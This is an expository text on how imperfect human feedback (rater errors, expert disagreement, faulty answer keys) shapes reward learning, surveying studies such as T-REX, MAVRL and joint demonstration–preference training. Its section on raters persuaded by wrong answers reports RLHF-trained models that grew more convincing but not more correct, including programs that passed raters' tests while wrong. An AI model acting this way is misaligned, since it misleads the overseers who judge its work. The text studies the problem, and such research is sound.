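Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026), in *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, tested whether a language model judge that cannot fix an error is also worse at seeing it. They took 500 hard questions, many about programming, mathematics and logic, with answers from a strong model. Another model, Gemini 3 Flash, made four faulty versions of each answer, for example by swapping cause and effect or leaving out a crucial step. Gemini 3 Flash and the much smaller Qwen3-8B then each revised every faulty answer twice, once with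 a hint that explained the fix and once without.

To test Gemini as a judge, the researchers showed it pairs of Qwen's revisions, one written with a hint and one without, and used only pairs in which the hinted revision alone had removed the error. Gemini chose the corrected revision 87.7% of the time when it had been able to fix the same error without a hint, and 72.2% of the time when it had needed one. Gemini's own revisions would not have worked, because wherever it had succeeded without a hint, both of its revisions were correct and the pair had no known winner.

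Errors that Gemini couldn't fix may be harder for any judge, so the gap alone doesn't show that the judge's ability is the limit. But when different models judged the same set of Qwen's pairs, Qwen chose correctly 67.6% of the time and the stronger Gemini 3.1 Pro about 81%, so ability does seem to matter.

But inability to see the error can't be the whole explanation. When Gemini 3.1 Pro compared an original answer with its faulty version, it preferred the original at least 96% of the time. When it compared two revisions by Gemini 3 Flash, only one of which removed the error, it chose correctly 54.6% of the time. The revisions made without a hint contained more stylistic changes, and Don-Yehiya and colleagues conclude that the judge favoured these even when the error remained.

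Models also decided whether each revision had removed the error. Human annotators largely agreed with those decisions on the artificial errors (Cohen's kappa of 0.81, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance). In a parallel test on complaints from real conversations, kappa was only 0.24, so the results from real conversations are much weaker evidence. Nobody checked the judges' choices between pairs, because people found it too hard to compare such long answers on so many subjects.

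People also struggle to judge answers to problems they can't solve. In *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026) showed high-school graduates a model's answers to problems from a difficult Indian engineering entrance exam. Half the answers were wrong. People who saw only the answer judged it correctly 53.8% of the time, barely better than guessing. An explanation arguing for the answer raised approval of right answers from about 61% to 75%, and of wrong answers from about 54% to 58%. People who saw arguments on both sides approved about 47% of the wrong answers. Each group had only 25 people, so differences of this size could be due to chance.

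### Raters persuaded by wrong answers

A learner that trains on approval may find out which errors raters miss. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, compared people's judgements of language models before and after such training. They gave 35 experienced readers three minutes to judge each answer to a question about a long passage. Ten students with programming experience had ten minutes to judge each program, and could run it on tests of their own. RLHF barely improved the models' accuracy, but raters approved their work more often, including when it was wrong:

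| Task | Wrong answers approved before RLHF | Wrong answers approved after RLHF |
|---|---|---|
| Questions, with a reward model trained for this task | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Questions, with a reward model trained on general preferences | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programming | 29.6% | 47.9% |

In a pilot study for the programming task, raters checked each program with an average of 2.4 simple tests, so Wen and colleagues imitated this by rewarding the model for passing the two easiest tests for each problem. After training, some of the model's wrong programs passed every test that raters wrote, and its wrong programs were harder to read. Raters spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs but made more mistakes in judging them. When the researchers rewarded correctness instead, the model's errors misled people far less often.

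It is less clear that ordinary RLHF has this effect. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, examined the code and found that the reward models for the question task never received the passage. The language model received so little of it during training that about 86–88% of the questions were impossible to answer. Training could therefore reward an answer for sounding right but could not check whether it was correct. In the programming task, about a third of the problem descriptions were cut short.

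Chandna and colleagues repeated the training for one of the two versions of the question task. They supplied the full passages, used a newer language model and had it reason before answering. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, whereas the original training had brought no improvement. When they withheld the passages but kept the other changes, the model learned little, though it did not become more persuasive at the expense of accuracy. The missing passages therefore don't fully explain the original result.

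They did not repeat the human study, and its results still show that raters short of time approve more wrong answers from a model that has learned to be convincing. It is unclear how often normal training produces such a model.

More experience with a model doesn't necessarily make people better at judging it. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) had people discuss five reasoning questions with a chatbot that always argued for the right answer with some people and the wrong answer with others. People who learned the correct answer after each conversation followed the reliable chatbot 67% of the time and the unreliable one 21% of the time. Among people who weren't told the answers, the unreliable chatbot persuaded them 48% of the time and the reliable one 38%, which was not a significant difference. Most raters of difficult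 work also aren't told afterwards whether they were right.

### Unfamiliar work and professional habits

A rater can also reject good work because it is unlike anything she would do. In March 2016, DeepMind's program AlphaGo played Lee Sedol, one of the world's best Go players. One of the English-language commentators, a top-ranked professional, called AlphaGo's 37th move in the second game very strange, and the other said he had thought it was a mistake. Fan Hui, the European champion, found it odd at first and then beautiful. AlphaGo had estimated the chance of a human playing that move at about one in 10,000, and it won the game.

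These were first reactions rather than considered ratings, and winning the game doesn't prove that the move was the best one available. But AlphaGo could learn moves like this because its later training rewarded it for winning games. If professionals had scored each move at first sight, they might have taught it to avoid such moves.

This bias can be written as a bonus for doing what is customary:

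score(a) = r(a) + k · log μ(a)

Here r(a) is the true value of an action, μ(a) is the probability that the rater would take it herself, and k measures how much she relies on custom. With k = 0.5, an action she would take once in 10,000 times starts about four points behind one she would take a third of the time. If engineers train a learner to maximise this score plus the usual bonus for variety, it takes each action with a probability proportional to

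μ(a)ᵏ · exp(r(a))

This mixes imitation and evaluation. Suppose the surgeon watches recordings of successful operations. She values a successful X at 10 and a successful Y at 7, but performs Y herself 79% of the time. If she scores only the results (k = 0), the machine learns to perform X 95% of the time. As her own habits influence her scores more, that falls to 84% at k = 1 and 27% at k = 3. The machine can therefore learn her habit even when she judges results she can see. Random mistakes would not have this effect, because they would favour X as often as Y.

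Experts with different habits may also disagree about the same work. Jafari, Rust and colleagues (2026), in *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback*, asked three psychiatrists to rate 360 AI-written answers to invented messages about mental health. After a 90-minute session to agree on how to use the scales, the psychiatrists scored each answer from 1 to 5 on eight qualities. The researchers measured agreement with the intraclass correlation, which is 1 if raters agree perfectly and near 0 if their scores give little information about which answers are better. Agreement ranged from 0.087 to 0.295, and values below 0.40 usually count as poor.

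Agreement was lowest on whether an answer was clear about the limits of AI. One psychiatrist, Rater C, gave 92% of the answers a 2 for this. Of the 170 answers that Rater A gave a 4, Rater C gave 163 a 2. In interviews afterwards, Rater C explained that they gave high marks only to answers that included an explicit statement that they came from an AI and not a professional. Rater A was satisfied if the answer didn't claim to be therapy and suggested professional help. Averaging a 4 and a 2 gives a 3, which the scale defines as a partial disclaimer in an answer that is still slightly too directive, although neither psychiatrist had seen that in the answer.

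The interviews also revealed broader differences, with Rater A putting avoiding harm first, Rater B caring most about whether the person would go on to seek help, and Rater C stressing the user's culture and circumstances. Jafari and colleagues conclude that the disagreements followed these ways of practising. This is convincing for the question of AI's limits, because Rater C described a rule that fits the scores.

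The evidence for the wider claim is weaker. Only one psychiatrist represented each approach, so we can't tell whether low scores came from the approach or from a strict rater. The psychiatrists described their approaches after rating, and the researchers looked in the interviews for explanations of disagreements they had already found. Raters A and C both specialise in children and adolescents, yet their average scores were the furthest apart. Jafari and colleagues also cite Rater C's high scores on the two harm scales as a sign that Rater C saw more danger in the answers. But a 5 on those scales means no harm, so Rater C apparently considered the answers safer than the other raters did.

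It is also unclear whether any of the psychiatrists was mistaken. Whether an AI should always say that it is an AI depends partly on values, and nobody knew how real patients would have responded. The scores alone don't show a learner whether a 2 reflects a danger to patients, a different view of what AI should do, or one psychiatrist's habit.

### Mistakes in the answer key

Developers often compare each answer with a solution that an expert worked out beforehand, so that they don't have to rely on a rater's impressions. The comparison is only as reliable as the expert's solution.

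*TheoPhysEval* (Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) tests theoretical physics with 50 unpublished research problems collected from specialists. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved 49 of them. The researchers initially marked several more of its answers wrong, but when they consulted the specialists, they found subtle errors in the specialists' own solutions. Once corrected, these solutions all agreed with the model's answers. Chandra and colleagues do not say how many such cases there were.

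A strong model's disagreement with the answer key was a reason to check the key. But if a model makes the same mistake as the expert, its answer matches the key, so checking only the answers marked wrong will miss the error.

*How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* (Ansari, Sun and colleagues, 2026) reports a larger audit of six physics tests. In three tests drawn from existing exercises and exams, physicists examined 152 cases in which OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol had apparently failed. They blamed the model for only four. The rest came from faulty questions, faulty reference solutions or automatic graders that marked correct answers wrong. One grader gave no credit for P/(3√6) because the key had the equivalent √6 P/18.

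In a fourth test, on condensed matter theory, the same grader marked the answers before and after the audit, which isolates the effect of the questions and solutions. The physicists repaired 29 of the 50 questions and dropped one, and GPT-5.6 Sol's score rose from 61.0% to 87.2%. Some repairs added a missing assumption instead of correcting a wrong solution, so the rise doesn't measure the experts' mistakes alone. But it shows how easily a test can understate a learner's ability once the learner is about as good as the people who wrote the test.

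### What a reward model learns from each mistake

Random mistakes make differences in quality look smaller but preserve the ranking. With β = 1, a gap in value of 3 means the surgeon prefers the result of a successful X to that of a successful Y about 95% of the time. If a clerk recorded one in five of her choices the wrong way round, the records would show X winning only 77% of the time, and a reward model fitted to those records would give a gap of about 1.2. More comparisons would make that estimate more precise but wouldn't restore the full gap. The estimate would still favor X by enough for the machine to perform it.

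When raters consistently make the same kind of mistake, the reward model learns the feature those mistakes share. Length is the best-known example. *A Long Way to Go* (2023) found that reward models were easily influenced by the length bias in people's preferences, and that rewarding length alone reproduced most of RLHF's improvement over imitation. A reward model can't distinguish long answers that raters preferred because they were better from those they preferred because they seemed thorough.

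| Kind of mistake | What the reward model learns | What more ratings of the same kind would do |
|---|---|---|
| Random slips | The right order, with smaller gaps | Make the order more certain |
| Errors that raters miss | That convincing work is as good as correct work | Strengthen the lesson |
| Distrust of unfamiliar work | To prefer what the raters would have done | Strengthen the lesson, unless new raters have different habits |
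| Isolated mistakes in a key | Mostly the right method, with some noise | Reduce their influence |
| The same mistake throughout a key | The expert's mistake | Strengthen the lesson |

The last two rows differ because a learner can gain only from mistakes it can predict. If an expert's answer key is wrong on one question in ten, a learner that solves everything correctly scores 90%. If the mistakes are unrelated slips, it can't improve on this without memorising them. But if they all come from the expert always omitting a factor of two in one type of problem, a learner that omits it too will score 100%.

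Adding raters can make matters worse. In the first row of Wen and colleagues' results, raters approved 41.0% of wrong answers before training and 65.1% afterwards. If every wrong answer were equally convincing and raters judged independently, a majority of 101 raters would approve a wrong answer about 3% of the time before training and more than 99% of the time afterwards. Real answers vary, so the change would be less extreme. A majority vote helps only while most raters see the error, and training a learner on their approval can lead it to make errors that most of them miss.

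Raters with different training would help if they noticed different errors or were used to different methods. Adding psychiatrists to the mental-health study would give a better estimate of what psychiatrists think on average, but finding out which answers help patients would require following the patients.

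## Combining signals and correcting for skill

Demonstrations are limited by how well a person can perform a task and judgements by how well they can assess it, and these limits often differ. For example, a surgeon who performs an operation badly can usually tell which of her operations went well. Some remedies use this difference to correct one kind of feedback with another. Others change what the rater sees or how researchers word the question.

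### Ranked demonstrations

The smallest addition to a set of demonstrations is a ranking. *Extrapolating Beyond Suboptimal Demonstrations via Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Observations* (Brown, Goo and colleagues, 2019) introduced T-REX, an algorithm that needs only recordings ranked from worst to best, even if all of them are poor. It treats each pair of demonstrations as a comparison in which the higher-ranked one is preferred, and fits a reward model to these comparisons in the usual way, except that the model scores situations, not actions. The learner then uses reinforcement learning to maximize that model's score. Twelve demonstrations of a game make only 66 pairs, so Brown and colleagues cut the demonstrations into short clips, which gave them thousands of pairs. Each clip kept the rank of the whole game, although a good game contains bad moments.

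Ordinary IRL looks for a reward function that makes the demonstrations seem nearly optimal, so the learner tends to end up close to the demonstrators. With a ranking, the reward function has to score better demonstrations higher than worse ones. Suppose three players of Breakout, a game about knocking bricks out of a wall, clear 5, 10 and 20 bricks. A reward of 1 per brick fits their order and implies that clearing 100 would be better still, though none of them has done it. But a reward that rises up to 20 bricks and then falls fits the order equally well. T-REX therefore assumes that the ranking is roughly right and that more of whatever separates good demonstrations from bad ones would still be better beyond the best demonstration.

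Brown and colleagues tested this on eight Atari games. The demonstrations came from game-playing programs at early stages of training. With the true ranking, T-REX beat the best demonstration in seven games and more than doubled its score in four. The researchers then paid crowd workers to say which of two recordings showed better play, and took the majority verdict of six for each pair. With these labels T-REX still beat the best demonstration in five games. The table shows some of the scores, each from the best of three training runs:

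| Game | Best demonstration | T-REX, true ranking | T-REX, crowd workers' labels | Accuracy of the labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breakout | 32 | 221 | 253 | 88% |
| Beam Rider | 1,332 | 3,336 | 3,457 | 63% |
| Enduro | 84 | 587 | 0.03 | 59% |
| Pong | −6 | −2 | −13 | 80% |
| Hero | 13,235 | 0 | 2.5 | 78% |

T-REX also learned from recordings of human novices, ranked by their true scores. It beat the best novice in three games out of five, and in Video Pinball it scored 20,000 against 4,210. It scored zero in Montezuma's Revenge and less than half the best novice's score in Ms Pacman. Both games, like Hero, involve finding a way through a maze while pursuing several objectives.

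Random errors in the ranking did limited harm. T-REX still worked for a simulated hopping robot when about 15% of the pairs were in the wrong order. A ranking that rewards the wrong thing is more dangerous. In Pong, the reward model learned to give higher rewards to long games that neither side clearly won. All the demonstrators lost, and the better ones probably took longer to lose, so game length matched their ranking well even though it was a poor guide to winning.

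The same could happen in a hospital that ranks its surgeons by the share of their operations that succeed. A reward of 1 for any success, whether at X or Y, explains this ranking perfectly. A machine trained on that reward would perform Y, because it succeeds at Y 98% of the time and at X 95%. It would lose 2.64 per operation by the surgeon's own values. The ranking accurately measures how reliably surgeons operate, but it doesn't measure how much good each operation does.

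Brown and colleagues also ranked demonstrations by date, assuming that a learner improves with practice. In most of their robot tests, ranking by date worked about as well as using the true ranking. For a person, it would work only if practice makes her better at what she values. A surgeon who performs Y every week gets better at Y, so her later recordings would contain better Ys and no good Xs.

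### Six kinds of feedback in the same tasks

In *Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types*, Metz, Geiszl and colleagues (2025) compared six kinds of feedback on ten simulated tasks, mostly walking robots and driving. The six were ratings, comparisons, demonstrations, corrections, descriptions and descriptive preferences. A description scores a group of similar situations and actions, and a descriptive preference compares two such groups. Programs generated all the feedback, with 10,000 examples of each kind per task.

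The two descriptive kinds of feedback usually trained the best agents, but demonstrations did better for a swimming robot. Several kinds matched or beat ordinary comparisons. The descriptions had an advantage because each one contained the average true reward of its group, which people could hardly provide.

In the walking tasks, reward models trained on demonstrations and corrections agreed less with the true reward than those trained on other kinds of feedback. Metz and colleagues say this is because demonstrations and corrections depend on the expert's policy, whereas the program derived the other kinds directly from the reward. Yet in a task with a humanoid robot, reward models trained on demonstrations still produced agents that came close to expert performance, even though the learned rewards matched the true ones poorly. A learner can therefore acquire good behaviour from demonstrations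 without finding out what the expert values, which becomes a problem if it later needs those values for an agent with different abilities.

The experiment provides little evidence about experts with limited skill, because the demonstrators were the best programs available and any errors the researchers added were random. Averaging the six reward models gave mixed results. It matched the best single kind of feedback for one running robot but did no better than a typical kind for a walking robot.

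### One reward function behind every signal

Averaging ignores the fact that a rating and a demonstration depend on the reward in different ways. Baur, Metz and colleagues (2026), in *MAVRL*, instead give each kind of feedback its own likelihood under one shared reward function R. The learner multiplies them:

P(R | all feedback) ∝ P(R) · P(comparisons | R) · P(demonstrations | R) · P(ratings | R) · P(stops | R)

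The four likelihoods rest on different behavioural models:

- For a comparison, the person follows the Boltzmann rule, based on the total reward of each clip.
- For a demonstration, she follows the Boltzmann rule at every step, based on the continuation value if an optimal policy takes over.
- For a rating, she judges the total reward with some noise and reports which of several bands it falls in. The learner estimates where the bands begin and end.
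- For a stop, the chance that she intervenes is 1 − exp(−λD). D is how far the agent's actions so far have fallen short of the best ones, with older mistakes counting less, and λ measures her impatience.

Calculating the result exactly would take too long, so one neural network estimates the reward of each action and how uncertain that estimate is, while another estimates continuation values. The likelihoods determine how much weight a demonstration gets relative to a rating, so nobody has to choose it. That weight is correct only if the behavioural models are right.

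A comparison can make a learner more confident in a wrong value if the learner has the expert's skill wrong. In the surgeon example, one learner wrongly assumed she had the machine's success rates. After eight Ys and two Xs, it assigned a 56% probability to a successful X being worth 7, 44% to 4, and almost none to the true value of 10. Suppose the surgeon now compares two recovered patients and prefers the result of X. A learner that knows her success rates goes from 75% to 86% confidence in the true value, while the mistaken learner goes from 56% to 93% confidence in 7. She would have to prefer X about 24 times in a row before the mistaken learner assigned 10 the same probability as 7, and another ten operations in the same proportions would double the number of comparisons needed.

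Baur and colleagues tested their method on three small grids and three standard control tasks, again with simulated feedback. They scored agents from 0 for random behaviour to 100 for an agent trained on the true reward, though an agent could exceed 100. In the main test, each kind of feedback came in a fixed amount, so the learner that used all four had more data. In a second test, every learner received the same total:

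| Task | Best single kind, main test | All four kinds, main test | Best single kind, equal totals | All four kinds, equal totals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grid with a cliff | 84 | 100 | 62 | 62 |
| Grid with few rewards | 95 | 100 | 70 | 53 |
| Grid with a trap | 78 | 95 | 75 | 46 |
| Acrobot | 100 | 98 | 100 | 100 |
| CartPole | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Lunar Lander | 116 | 94 | 116 | 112 |

Most of the advantage of using all four kinds of feedback disappears when the total amount of feedback is equal. Some pairs did better, such as demonstrations with ratings, which scored 99 on the grid with a cliff. Adding another kind of feedback can therefore help if it is easy to collect, but replacing an informative kind with a mixture may not help. How the learner combines the signals also matters. Averaging separately trained reward models scored only 55 on the cliff grid and 47 on the trap grid.

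The researchers then had the learner misjudge one kind of feedback at a time. On the first two grids, the learner kept at least 90% of its score when it misjudged the comparisons, ratings or stops. But when it took a very erratic demonstrator for a nearly perfect one, its score fell from 100 to 38 on the cliff grid and to 50 on the grid with few rewards. The data for each grid contained 64 comparisons, 64 ratings, 256 stops and only one demonstration. A single demonstration can therefore outweigh hundreds of other signals if the learner overestimates the demonstrator's skill. This demonstrator's errors were random, which is the milder case.

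### Joint training of language models

Developers of language models already use both demonstrations and comparisons, but in separate stages. They train the model to imitate good answers, then fit a reward model to the comparisons alone. Li, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *Learning Reward and Policy Jointly from Demonstration and Preference Improves Alignment*, argue that this wastes what the demonstrations reveal about people's preferences. Their method fits one reward model to both by maximising

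w · (fit to the demonstrations) + (fit to the comparisons)

where w sets the weight of the demonstrations. It alternates between two steps. The first improves the language model under the current reward model. The second changes the reward model so that it predicts the comparisons better and scores demonstrated answers higher than answers the language model has just written. Once the language model writes like the demonstrators, the demonstrations no longer push the reward model in any direction.

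Li and colleagues also work out what both methods do in a simple setting with a fixed list of answers. Standard RLHF adds the rewards implied by the two datasets, which multiplies the odds. With two answers and equal weights, the joint method in effect counts each demonstration and each comparison as one vote. Suppose 100 demonstrations split evenly between the answers, and the only two comparisons both favour the first. Standard RLHF, fitted without any restraint, would always give the first answer. The joint method would give it 51% of the time, which is a much more sensible response to two comparisons.

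Counting votes works less well when the demonstrations reflect limited skill. If the surgeon performs X in 21 operations out of 100 and prefers its result in 19 comparisons out of 20, the joint method adds the counts and performs X in 40 cases out of 120, or 33%. Standard RLHF multiplies odds of 21 to 79 by odds of 19 to 1 and performs X 83% of the time. The joint method gives the larger dataset more weight because it assumes that demonstrations and comparisons express the same preferences. Here the larger dataset is the demonstrations, which are misleading because they reflect the surgeon's limited skill.

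In the experiments, the joint method did better than standard RLHF. With language models of 160 million to 2.8 billion parameters, it earned higher scores from a separate reward model, even when the researchers varied the proportions of the two datasets. A 7-billion-parameter model trained this way also did better on average across six tests of reasoning and knowledge. However, the demonstrations for the smaller models were 10,000 model-written answers that had won comparisons. These demonstrations already agreed with the comparisons, so those experiments could not test what happens when an expert's performance and judgement conflict.

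### Changing the rater's task

Instead of adapting the learner to people, researchers can ask people to judge in the way the learner assumes. In the delivery-van game, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues tried to move people towards one of two rules, judging by the reward inside each clip or judging by regret. They displayed the relevant numbers beside the clips, taught people to calculate them, or changed only the question. The table gives the share of choices that matched the rule, without the intervention and with it:

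| Intervention | Reward inside the clip | Regret |
|---|---|---|
| Numbers on display | 49% → 75% | 56% → 76% |
| Lessons, then the same game | 54% → 76% | 69% → 75% |
| Lessons, then a different game | 60% → 86% | 73% → 73% |
| Different question | 55% → 65% | 70% → 69% |

Showing people the numbers had a large effect, but it requires knowing the reward that the learner is supposed to discover. Lessons are more practical. Lessons in the simpler rule carried over to a new game about a spaceship, but lessons in regret did not, perhaps because people found regret tiring to calculate. People reported more difficulty concentrating with regret, and they already leaned towards it without any lessons.

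The wording of a question had smaller and less predictable effects. Asking which path had "better immediate outcomes" moved choices towards the reward inside the clip, while asking which reflected "better decision-making" barely changed them. In a version of the game with random tunnels, one question was meant to make people count luck as well as decisions, but it moved their choices towards regret, which ignores luck.

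Each group had only nine or ten people, except in the display test, which had about 40 per group. The statistical tests treated several hundred choices per group as separate observations, so the results are probably less certain than they appear. The researchers also excluded 33 of the 60 people in the test of different questions.

Choices that fit the assumed rule better usually gave better reward functions, but the learner often did badly when people had been taught to add up the reward inside a clip. Adding comparisons with clips that ended early improved its results, as it had in the original van study.

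### Information and steering

These interventions change how people turn values into answers, and the learner can correct for that if it is given the rule they followed. They may also change which values people express. People who had learned to add up the reward inside a clip rated their agreement with that rule at 4.2 on average, on a scale from 1 (always disagreed) to 7 (always agreed). People who had learned the regret rule rated theirs at 6.3. So the first group often gave answers they did not fully endorse. Those answers did no harm in a game whose goal the researchers had set, but with a real expert nobody could check the answers against a known goal. A better fit to the learner's model would not show that the answers reflected the expert's values either, since raters who always obeyed an instruction to prefer longer answers would fit a model of that instruction perfectly.

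Showing raters what the agent can do is easier to defend, because it corrects a belief and leaves the judgement to them. The surgeon should recommend X for the machine if she thinks it succeeds more than 68.6% of the time. Five successes in a row would be weak evidence of this, because a machine exactly at that threshold would achieve them about 15% of the time. Such a machine would succeed in at least 19 of 20 operations only about 0.5% of the time, so a record of one failure in 20 should convince her that the machine is above the threshold.

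The same recordings can also steer her. If a machine succeeds at X half the time, about ten of 20 operations will succeed, and someone could mislead her by showing only five of those successes, without telling her anything false. Priming experiments show that descriptions of an agent can shift people's preferences. To avoid steering her, researchers should show every attempt or a random sample, include the failures, and avoid suggesting which answer they want. They could also ask her to estimate the success rate before and after watching, to check whether her estimate moves closer to the real rate. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues did not test this approach in any of their interventions.

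### Choosing a remedy

The best remedy depends on whether the expert's skill or her judgement is the weaker source of information:

| Situation | What to try first | What has to be true | Evidence from real people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goals clear, skill low | Comparisons of finished results, or ranked demonstrations | She can recognise a better result | T-REX with novices' games and with crowd workers' labels, but not with both together |
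| Skill high, goals hard to state | Demonstrations, then comparisons to refine them | The learner has similar abilities and information | Little for joint training, whose demonstrations came from a language model |
| Neither reliable | Measured outcomes and judges with different training | The outcomes capture what people value | Lessons and reworded questions, but only in games with known goals |

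The surgeon belongs in the first row. Her comparisons of recovered patients should be given more weight than her choice of operation, and a learner that uses both needs an estimate of her success rates. Methods that estimate demonstrators' expertise can help if she sometimes attempts X. The shopping experiment with real people also suggests that modelling a partner's skills is worthwhile.

A master surgeon who cannot explain her choices belongs in the second row. Joint training suits her better because her demonstrations and comparisons should agree. If the learner is much weaker than she is, weighting its corrections by the outcome could help, though the distillation experiments tested this only on language models.

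Combining signals is riskiest in the third row. A surgeon who performs X badly and also distrusts it out of habit will demonstrate Y and rate Y highly. Under either MAVRL or joint training, this agreement would increase the model's confidence in Y. Feedback from surgeons at a hospital where X is routine could expose the mistake, as could records of how patients fared after each operation.
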